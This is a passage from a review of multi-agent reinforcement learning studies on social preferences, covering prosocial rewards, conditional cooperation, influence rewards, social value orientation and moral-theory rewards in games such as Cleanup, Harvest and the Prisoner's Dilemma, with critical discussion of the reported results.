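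Even when every agent is prosocial, the benefits can go to a few. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents that each received their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. In both Cleanup and Harvest, the best fraction was 0.85, and it raised the collective return. Yet in every Cleanup group that collected more than 20 points, at least one member earned zero or less. Mohamed and colleagues later found the same pattern with another learning method. Their benevolent agents, which gained when the others' average reward rose, collected 1,530 points per episode in a five-agent Cleanup. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. An agent that values the total has little reason to care who eats the apples, and a group learns faster if the same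 members always clean.

### Reciprocity judged by results

People often avoid exploitation by cooperating only with those who cooperate. Tit-for-tat, the classic strategy of this kind, begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. To use it, the agent must see what the partner did and know whether it counts as cooperation, which is hard when cooperation takes many steps and happens partly out of sight.

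Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that looks only at its own rewards. They first train two policies by letting copies of an agent play each other. One pair learns from the sum of both players' rewards and becomes cooperative, while the other pair learns from individual rewards and becomes selfish. During the game, the finished agent keeps track of its average reward and compares it with a threshold:

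$$T = (1-\ell)\,\rho_{CC} + \ell\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here ρ_CC is the average reward the agent would get if both players cooperated, ρ_CD is what it would get by cooperating with a defector, and ℓ, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. The agent follows the cooperative policy above the threshold and the selfish one otherwise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two averages are 3 and 1, so a leniency of 0.25 gives a threshold of 2.5. Suppose both players cooperate for ten rounds, and then the partner starts defecting. The agent now gets 1 point per round, and after four rounds of this its average is about 2.4, so it defects too. Mutual defection gives each player 2 points a round, which cannot bring the agent's average back above 2.5. To restore cooperation, the partner has to cooperate while the agent is still defecting, which gives the agent 4 points a round. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare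 this to giving flowers as an apology.

They prove two long-run guarantees for games in which any pair of policies eventually settles to a steady average reward. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the full reward for mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection. A partner can still gain by defecting occasionally while keeping the agent's average above the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, a partner that repeatedly cooperates four times and then defects once keeps the agent's average at 2.6 or higher, so the agent never retaliates. The partner averages 3.2 points, more than an honest cooperator gets. A stricter threshold limits this kind of cheating but makes the agent more likely to punish a cooperative partner after a run of bad luck.

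Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in a game called Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. If a player leaves them alone, they swim across and mature, and are then worth 3 points to the other player. The agent kept cooperating with partners that spared the young fish, and soon stopped cooperating with partners that caught everything.

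A second test used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint plan is never to score. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator earned 18.4 points less than a defector would have, and the conditional cooperator only 4.6 less. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the harm random. A player who conceded a point had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The average harm was the same, but the conditional cooperator's shortfall against a defector grew to 12.2, because the damage could take too long to appear in a game of 1,000 steps. An agent that needed more computation, because it estimated the expected effect of each of its partner's moves, fell short by only 3.1.

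"Consequentialist" in the title means that the agent judges its partner by results rather than choices. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference with an experiment in which one person chooses between two dice, one likely to split some money evenly and the other unlikely to. The agent would treat someone who chose the first die but rolled an uneven split as a defector. People in the experiment partly share this weakness, because they also put a lot of weight on the roll.

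The designers wrote the rule that switches the agent between its two policies, so the agent doesn't learn to value reciprocity. Its reciprocity is therefore not a social preference in the same sense as guilt or a shared reward. Concern for the partner comes only from training the cooperative policy, which aims for the highest total reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that this definition of cooperation suits symmetric games like theirs, but that people also care about inequality and social norms.

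### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

Prosocial agents, like inequity-averse ones, usually learn from other agents' exact rewards, which are rarely available outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. If cooperation depends on this information, success in a simulation is weak evidence that agents could learn to cooperate without it.

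As in their experiments with inequity aversion, Mohamed and colleagues have each agent judge the others by what it has learned about its own reward. If f_i is the function agent i has learned for predicting its own reward, its *self-referenced* estimate of agent j's reward is

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

Here o_j and o′_j are what agent j observes before and after its action a_j. The result is what agent i would expect to earn in agent j's place. The designer can use it in formulas for both benevolence and inequity aversion.

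The game Escape Room shows why this can be enough. At least three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to anyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. Benevolent agents reached the best total whether they used self-referenced estimates or saw the true rewards. An agent that has walked through the open door has learned what that is worth, so it can recognise the benefit when another agent does it.

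The designer can add the estimates to the agent's reward, or leave the reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly the agent reinforces each action, giving extra credit to actions after which the others did better than expected. Inequity aversion needed the first method. Benevolence generally did better with the second, and Mohamed and colleagues found that this method also remained effective when agents saw only part of the map. In Harvest, benevolent agents using the second method earned twice the collective return of selfish learners, although benevolent agents that saw the true rewards earned still more. In Cleanup, the poorest agent earned 83 points with this method instead of nothing, but the two poorest still did most of the cleaning.

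The method still relies on some unrealistic assumptions. During training, each agent receives everything the others observe and do. The estimates also match the true rewards only if everyone values the same things equally. To test the effect of unequal values, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 point to the rest. The self-referenced agents still cooperated and still divided the return more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. However, no method led the group to leave more apples for those who valued them more. Even agents that knew the true values ignored them, so the experiment cannot show how much harm comes from judging others by one's own tastes.

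### Rewarding an agent for changing what others do

Jaques and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden rewards in a different way, by rewarding agents for their influence on what others do. An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its game reward and an influence reward. For agent k, the influence reward is

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

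The first probability is how likely agent j is to take each action, given what k actually did. The second averages this over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. Suppose k moves or stands still with equal probability, and j heads north 90% of the time if k moves but 10% of the time if k stands still. On average, j heads north half the time. When k moves, its influence reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignores k, the reward is zero.

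In one Cleanup group, a single agent with this reward learned to move only when going after an apple. Other agents, which could not see the whole field, began to use its movements as a sign that apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

They tested three versions. The basic one calculates influence directly from the other agents' policies. Another rewards influence through messages, and a third has each agent learn to predict what the others will do, so that it can estimate its influence without access to their policies. These were the final collective returns, alongside those that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity aversion:

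| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the selfish agents. The claim that influence outperforms inequity aversion has weaker support, because no single version did so in both games. The scores also come from the best settings found in a search, and Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. They had a good reason, since an agent that collects no apples makes it easier for the others to harvest sustainably, which raises the total.

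Whether influence is a social preference depends on how broadly one uses the term. An agent with the influence reward cares about something besides its own payoff, but the reward formula includes no one's welfare and no rule of conduct. Jaques and colleagues show that the reward can lead to helpful behaviour in a small test where one agent is trapped in a box and another can either let it out or eat apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of runs. But they were rewarded for changing the other agent's behaviour, and would have been rewarded just as much if the change had left that agent worse off.

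Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. They argue that influence through messages is safer, because a listener that learns only from its own game reward will ignore messages that don't help it. Their data support this, since agents influenced more often by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They caution that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that misleads its listeners loses its influence over time.

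The argument does not extend to influence through actions. An agent that runs from a fining beam also acts in its own interest, and the agent that aimed the beam has influenced it. Jaques and colleagues cite a project that designed better enemies for video games using a related measure, the power to affect a player's next state. Influence may help agents coordinate, but whether anyone benefits depends on the game and on what the other agents have learned.

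### A moral theory as weights on other people

The models so far treat all other agents alike, but people do not, as Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) observe in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. Some societies condemn favouring relatives as nepotism, and others regard it as a duty. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted to explain how children learn such standards from the few decisions they see.

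In their model, a person's utility combines their own welfare with everyone else's:

$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j$$

Here R is a person's welfare, γ (earlier a discount factor) is now how much weight person i gives to others overall, and α_ij is how much i values person j. The values of α_ij come mostly from the weights a person assigns to six general principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people one has cooperated with) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). Someone who gives 0.2 to self, 0.4 to kin, 0.3 to the in-group and 0.1 to all people would value a sister in the same group at 0.8 and a stranger outside it at 0.1. The model can also include a personal attachment to a particular individual that doesn't depend on these principles.

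A learner infers weights from choices using Bayes' rule, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. If someone repeatedly gives up a little to help strangers a lot, a high weight on "all people" becomes more likely. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can use each observation to improve its estimates for people it has hardly seen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups and gave learners between 500 and 2,000 observations, mostly of their own relatives and group. The learners soon worked out the values of those close to them but remained unsure about the other group.

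Learners then choose their own weights in two ways. Under *external alignment*, they move their weights towards those of people they value, starting with a caregiver. Under *internal alignment*, they change their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. He can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to everyone outside his group.

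External alignment passes values from one generation to the next and can spread those of an admired figure, but it only mixes existing values. In simulations that began with high weights on kin and in-group, values became impartial only with internal alignment. When 25% of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial values dominated after three generations. When only 5% did, little changed. When people formed attachments mainly with those they met often, who were usually in their own group, the shift took around ten generations even at 25%.

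Change in the other direction was harder. A society that began with impartial values kept them even when nearly all new attachments were within the group, because an impartial theory already values the group's members. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". The name overstates the result, since the simulation included only positive attachments. In a separate test, a single learner that came to hate a member of another group did become less impartial. These simulations work out the consequences of assumptions about learning and don't use historical data, so they cannot show that actual moral change happened this way.

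The model is also an awkward example of a single preference, because one person can hold six principles at once, and people and groups can weigh them differently. It is single only in the sense that every principle concerns whose welfare counts and by how much. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that it leaves out rules that forbid an act regardless of its consequences, rewards in proportion to merit or effort, and values that people refuse to trade against each other.

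### What each model counts

Apart from an agent's own game reward, each model makes a single quantity matter. As a result, each gives the same value to some situations that a person might judge very differently:

| Model | The only quantity that matters | What the model cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial agent | The partner's reward | Equal and unequal splits of the same total, if it weighs both rewards equally |
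| Conditional cooperator | The total reward when defining cooperation, and its own past reward when judging a partner | A partner's betrayal and bad luck |
| Self-referenced benevolence | What the agent would earn in the others' place | Outcomes the others value and outcomes only the agent would value |
| Social influence | The change in what others are likely to do | Help and harm that change behaviour equally |
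| Moral theory as weights | Each person's welfare, weighted by relationship | Keeping and breaking a promise, if everyone's welfare is the same |

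## Simulations of populations that differ in concern for others

In the experiments described so far, designers gave every agent in a group the same social preference, or gave it to some agents and left the rest selfish. People's concern for others varies more gradually. Psychologists describe these differences with *social value orientation* (SVO), an angle that represents how someone wants reward divided between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues built this angle into learning agents to train populations whose members care about others to different degrees.

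### From a person's choices to an agent's target

Psychologists estimate a person's angle from how they divide money. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes the ring measure, in which a participant plays 24 small dictator games. Each possible division is a point on a circle, with the participant's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. The chosen points are added as vectors, and the angle of their sum is the participant's orientation. Someone who considers only their own payoff has an angle of 0°, someone who weighs both payoffs equally has an angle of 45°, and a pure altruist has an angle of 90°. Competitors, who give up money to stay ahead, have negative angles.

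McKee and colleagues calculate an angle from the rewards that agents actually receive. The *reward angle* for agent i is

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where r_i is the agent's own reward and r̄_{−i} is the average reward of the others. Both are smoothed over time, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues. The agent's SVO is its target angle, and it pays a penalty for missing the target:

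$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\,\theta^{SVO} - \theta(R)\,\big|$$

The weight w sets how much each degree of error costs. The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier shows what this means for an agent with a target of 45°:

| Outcome for the player | Payoffs to self and other | Reward angle | Distance from 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 45° | 0° |
| Defects against a cooperator | 4 and 1 | 14° | 31° |
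| Cooperates with a defector | 1 and 4 | 76° | 31° |
| Both defect | 2 and 2 | 45° | 0° |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both match a 45° target exactly, so the penalty depends on how equal the rewards are and not on their total. The agent prefers 3 each to 2 each only because its own game reward is higher. A 45° agent behaves much like an inequity-averse one with equal amounts of guilt and envy, so a large enough penalty removes greed (the incentive to defect against a cooperator) but not fear (the incentive to defect against a defector).

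The formula also penalizes an agent with a target of 0° more when it and its partner each get 3 than when it gets 4 and its partner gets 1, because the partner gets more when the rewards are equal. Taken literally, the formula makes this agent slightly competitive, although McKee and colleagues call it individualistic.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

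$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

Under the second formula, an agent at 0° counts only its own reward. At 45° the two weights are equal, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent does better to cooperate whatever its partner does. This formula is closer to the psychological definition, in which the orientation is a pair of weights on two payoffs. "45° agents" can have quite different motives in papers that use different formulas. Because the second formula averages the others' rewards, an agent in a group of five gives every member, including itself, the same weight only at about 76°.

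A designer can also reward equality and a high total together. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this with a formula from economics:

$$U = \big(\alpha\, r_{self}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{other}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, this is the ordinary average of the two rewards. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality. At ρ = −1, payoffs of 3 and 3 are worth 3, payoffs of 2 and 2 are worth 2, and payoffs of 4 and 1 are worth only 1.6. Separating these cases takes two numbers, so a single angle is not enough.

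### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch and Cleanup, drawing five members at random for each episode. In each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of three targets (0°, 45° and 90°). They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each member's target from a normal distribution with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

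The equality score here runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents get the same positive reward. These are the averages after training:

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
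| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform 45° populations divided the apples almost perfectly evenly, which their formula rewards, but collected little more than the 0° agents. In Cleanup, they collected almost nothing.

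In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists had the highest collective return of any group, 1552.7, but an equality score of only 0.29. In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° did better than uniform altruists on both measures, with a collective return of 1938.5 against 563.8 and an equality score of 0.87 against 0.41. McKee and colleagues chose the weight w for each game to maximize uniform altruists' collective return, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the altruists' lower scores in Cleanup.

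Because collective return can be high even when rewards are very unequal, McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, the reward of the member in the middle, which stays low when a few members take nearly everything. Across all populations, the median in HarvestPatch was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

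### How altruists become workers and receivers

In a population whose members are all equally altruistic, each member meets its target only when the others get the reward. They cannot all meet their targets at once, because somebody has to eat the apples. According to McKee and colleagues, most members settle into supporting the group, while a few settle into accepting what the group produces, even though this goes against their own targets.

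The way the reward angle is calculated helps explain why these roles last. Suppose one agent in a group of five has 20 points and the other four have none. For each of the four, the others average 5 points, so the angle is 90°, which is the target, and there is no penalty. If one of these workers then ate an apple, its angle would be about 11° off target, and it would be penalized until the smoothed reward faded. The receiver's angle is 0°, already as far from the target as non-negative rewards allow. Another apple would give it a point without increasing its penalty, so it has an incentive to keep eating.

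McKee and colleagues connect this to an older observation from interdependence theory. When one person acts to maximise a partner's outcome, the partner often does better by pursuing their own payoffs than by being equally selfless.

They regard the split as a failure of training because agents kept their roles regardless of whom they were grouped with. An agent that does only one job adds little to a group that already has four others doing it. By contrast, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, set out to produce a stable division of labour, which they treat as the way human societies solve such dilemmas. In their method, agents learn to share rewards, so one that cleans can benefit from what another harvests, whereas the uniform altruists divided the labour without sharing the rewards.

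Agents can also take on different roles without differing in their concern for others. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of the same language model played a version of Cleanup and wrote down lessons after each trial. One noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, while another in the same group had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten nothing. Cleaning is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an altruistic motive.

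### Does diversity itself help?

McKee and colleagues conclude that agents trained in mixed populations learn especially general and successful policies. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work by a DeepMind team that included McKee, repeats this conclusion and suggests that evolution may favour such diversity. The results are real, but the comparison behind them mixes up two things.

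The median returns pool populations with different mean angles. The uniform populations were split equally among 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had five means from 15° to 75°. Both sets average 45°, but that doesn't make the comparison fair, because results don't rise steadily with the angle. In Cleanup, mixed populations with means of 45° or below collected almost nothing, and nearly all of the mixed populations' advantage comes from those with means of 60° and 75°. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform populations at either angle, so 30 agents that all had a target of 75° might have done just as well.

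In HarvestPatch, the populations made up entirely of altruists probably account for much of the gap. The collective returns appear to be totals for all 30 members. If so, members of the uniform populations at 0° and 45° averaged about 20 and 22 points, divided almost evenly among them. A pooled median of 15.8 then implies a median of about 6 for the altruists, although their mean was 52. This would be an interesting but narrower result, showing that the typical member does badly when every member is completely altruistic.

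The only mean angle tested in both mixed and uniform populations was 45°. At that angle, mixed populations collected 764 points in HarvestPatch and uniform ones 666, but the mixed results varied widely (standard deviation 236). Neither kind collected much reward in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues also checked whether a wider spread of angles improved returns among the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median return when the mean angle was high (p = 0.030). They found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

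So diversity may help, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of a high average concern for others that stops short of complete altruism. They lack a simple comparison between uniform populations trained at 60° and 75° and mixed populations with the same means. This comparison would also be faster to run now than in 2020. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides versions of Cleanup, Harvest and other dilemmas that train agents at least 50 times faster than an earlier standard set of games. It includes the original penalty formula, again limited to angles from 0° to 90°.

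### What different angles change

The evidence that the angle changes behaviour is stronger than the evidence that diversity improves results. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game, both with a mean angle of 75°. In HarvestPatch, members with higher angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and were more likely to set off for the river while apples were still in view.

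Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether this holds in games with other incentives. They used the weighted-sum formula to train agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on grid versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet, and their mixes determine the payoffs. Selfish agents trained the same way all collected similar mixes, while agents with different angles collected clearly different ones in all three games. Agents with higher angles behaved more altruistically.

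A fourth game had five players and four kinds of mushroom. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, green reward everyone, and blue reward everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms slightly reduce the eater's reward and destroy red mushrooms that others could have eaten. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate red and sometimes orange. This fits the formula, since an agent at −15° gains from giving up 1 point if the others then lose more than about 3.7 points on average.

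Madhushani and colleagues then trained a new, selfish agent with these agents as partners and tested it with unfamiliar ones. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned the reverse, which is the best response in that game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it always defected. Its partners in that game either cooperated or defected regardless of what anyone else did, and defection is the best response to both.

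Training with varied partners had little practical benefit. On a scale from 0 for the worst agent in each test to 1 for the best, agents trained with varied partners scored 0.88 in the Stag Hunt, compared with 0.86 for agents trained with selfish partners. They scored lower than those agents in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and in the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78). An agent does not learn to reciprocate from partners who differ in how much they care about others if none of those partners reciprocates.

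### Preferences that change every episode

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) got agents to reciprocate by varying their preferences in another way. At the start of each training episode, he divided the agents into random groups and had the members of each group share rewards in random proportions. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these proportions, with more noise for some agents than for others. The idea is that an agent has to watch what another does when it is unsure whether the other is a friend. Baker then tested the agents with no sharing and no noise, so that each played only for its own reward.

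In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained on their own rewards always defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This cooperation required the agents to have different information about the preferences. They always defected when Baker gave both agents the same noisy information. When each agent's noise was independent but at the same level, they cooperated but were easier to exploit.

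In groups of three, an agent watched a stranger play and then played against it in the final round. Agents trained with uncertain preferences usually defected against strangers that had defected and cooperated with those that had cooperated. Selfish agents, and agents trained with random preferences but no uncertainty, never learned to do this.

The results were less attractive in Oasis, a survival game with three agents and enough food for two. Training with uncertain preferences raised average reward and reduced the number of deaths, but the same agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The average improved because the other two agents had formed a lasting alliance and shut out the third.

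In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's method reached collective returns comparable to those in earlier papers. Randomising the preferences was enough, and uncertainty made no difference. The agents had no social preferences when he tested them, so his results concern what agents learn from varied experience and don't show that a society does better when its members have lasting differences.

### The rest of the ring

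Long, Wen and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea in *Role Play*. They trained one network to act according to whichever orientation it receives as input, and a second to predict the other players' orientations. They defined eight orientations around the whole ring, including competitive, sadistic and masochistic ones, and reported that their agents outperformed others when paired with unfamiliar partners in Harvest and Cleanup. They aimed to build an agent that adapts to anyone, so they did not test which mixture of orientations is good for a group.

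Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in a network and varied which neighbours each agent gave weight to, by adding a share of those neighbours' earnings to its reward. The neighbours were either all those directly connected to the agent, only those who were also connected to each other, or only those on the way to the best-placed agent in the network. Which neighbours counted affected how often agents fired at one another in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup.

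None of these researchers set out to match the mixture of preferences in a real population. McKee and colleagues drew their angles from convenient distributions. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a simulated population would succeed only if it contained conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in roughly the proportions found among people facing the same incentives, regardless of how much it harvested.

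By that standard, the parts of the ring that these studies left out matter. McKee and colleagues kept to angles between 0° and 90° because these were closest to earlier work on shared rewards, but they note that other angles also represent interesting preferences. Madhushani and colleagues went only to −15°, while a competitor who cares only about its lead would be at −45°. Baker used only positive sharing, but added that in later trials antisocial preferences had made reputations emerge much more stably. He gave no data, but his remark suggests that leaving out spiteful agents could change what the others learn, as well as make the population less realistic.

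Adding those angles would still place every agent on a single payoff-based scale, but agents that follow different moral theories can differ in ways such a scale can't represent. If a player defects while its partner cooperates, and the player receives 4 and the partner 1, the reward angle is 14°. The angle is the same whether the player betrayed a partner who had always cooperated or retaliated against one who defected in the previous round, so no target angle can make the agent value the two cases differently.

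## Simulations of agents rewarded by different moral theories

An agent can treat betrayal and retaliation differently only if its reward depends on what its partner did earlier. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues trained an agent with such a reward, along with agents whose rewards represent utilitarianism and the virtues of fairness and kindness. They paired these agents with each other and with a selfish agent to see what difference the moral theory makes.

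### Five moral rewards

The *utilitarian* agent's reward is the sum of both players' game rewards. The *virtue-equality* agent's reward is the equality score of the round, which is 1 when both players earn the same. The *virtue-kindness* agent gets a fixed reward ξ whenever it cooperates. The *deontological* agent loses ξ if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and gets 0 in every other case. The *virtue-mixed* agent combines equality and kindness:

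$$U = \beta\left(1-\frac{|R_M-R_O|}{R_M+R_O}\right) + (1-\beta)\,k$$

Here R_M and R_O are the game rewards of the moral agent and its partner, and k is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. Tennant and colleagues set β to 0.5 and ξ to 5. They chose 5, which is similar to the highest payoff in any of their games, to make ξ a strong signal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 2, the agents get these rewards:

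| Agent | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Deontological | 0 | −5 if the partner cooperated last round, otherwise 0 | 0 | −5 if the partner cooperated last round, otherwise 0 |

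The utilitarian, kind and mixed agents get more reward by cooperating, whatever their partner does. The equality agent gets the most reward by making the same move as its partner, and it gets as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

The deontological agent's reward doesn't depend on its partner's current move. If the partner cooperated last round and both players now defect, they get 2 points each, but the agent still loses 5 for breaking the norm. If the partner defected last round and now cooperates, the agent can exploit it without penalty.

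### Pairs of learners in three games

Tennant and colleagues trained every pair of agents drawn from these five and a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. They used the table-based Q-learning described earlier, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds for each pair.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated, and the selfish agent exploited them in every run. The equality agent avoided this by defecting against the selfish agent in every run. But two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs.

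The selfish agent cooperated more often in the other two games:

| Result at the end of training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish agent and one of the four cooperative types both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| A selfish agent and an equality agent both cooperate | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

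Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agent's behaviour to the payoffs, since the Volunteer's Dilemma involves no fear and the Stag Hunt no greed. But incomplete learning probably explains part of it. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent gets a higher reward by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. An agent that had fully learned both games would always make those choices, yet the selfish agent exploited its partners in up to 43% of Stag Hunt runs.

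The early rounds may explain this. While its partner still moves at random, a selfish agent in either game averages 3 points whether it cooperates or defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averages 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it can learn the difference from the start. Every entry in the agent's table starts at 0 and grows with each update, so the move that the agent happens to choose more often may keep the higher value until random play ends.

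The equality agent has the same problem, because both moves earn it 0.7 on average against a random partner. Tennant and colleagues found that it slowly became fully cooperative when they trained it for longer, and they attribute its defections to slow learning. Slow learning explains why it sometimes exploited partners that always cooperated, since defecting earned it 0.4 per round and cooperating would have earned it 1. It is a weaker explanation for why two equality agents both defect, because they already get the highest reward available.

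### Four theories and one behaviour

Four different moral rewards led to the same behaviour in all three games. Only the utilitarian agent was rewarded for the collective return, yet the deontological, kind and mixed agents achieved just as high a collective return. They also produced more equal payoffs than the agent rewarded for equality. The experiment shows that an agent will learn to cooperate if its reward always favours cooperation, and that a selfish partner can then exploit it. It provides very little evidence about how utilitarians differ from people who follow norms or cultivate kindness.

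The utilitarian and kind agents behave alike partly because of the games used. In each game, cooperating raises the total reward whatever the other player does, so both agents have the same best move. A different game could separate them. For example, if mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma paid 2.5 points each, and cooperating with a defector paid the cooperator 0 and the defector 4, cooperating with a defector would give a total of 4 and defecting a total of 5. The utilitarian agent should then defect against a defector, while the kind agent should still cooperate.

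Agents rewarded by different moral theories would agree about how to treat a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires mutual cooperation to produce a higher total payoff than exploitation, so a utilitarian never has a reason to exploit a cooperator in such a game. The definition therefore excludes conflicts in which betraying one person would benefit the group, a standard test case for utilitarianism.

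The deontological agent's constant cooperation with a selfish agent that always defects is also poor evidence that agents with this norm are easy to exploit, because the reward formula does not explain it. After its partner defects, the deontological agent's reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Future rewards do not break the tie, because the agent can always avoid later penalties by cooperating. Both entries in its table should therefore stay at exactly 0, so its cooperation must come from something else, perhaps a program that picks "cooperate" whenever two entries are equal. If the program broke ties at random, the agent would defect about half the time and the selfish agent would exploit it half as often.

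The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one, and only a very high weight on equality (β) made it more defensive. The weight must be high because, against a defector, the agent gets 1 − 0.6β for cooperating and β for defecting, so defecting is better only when β is above 0.625.

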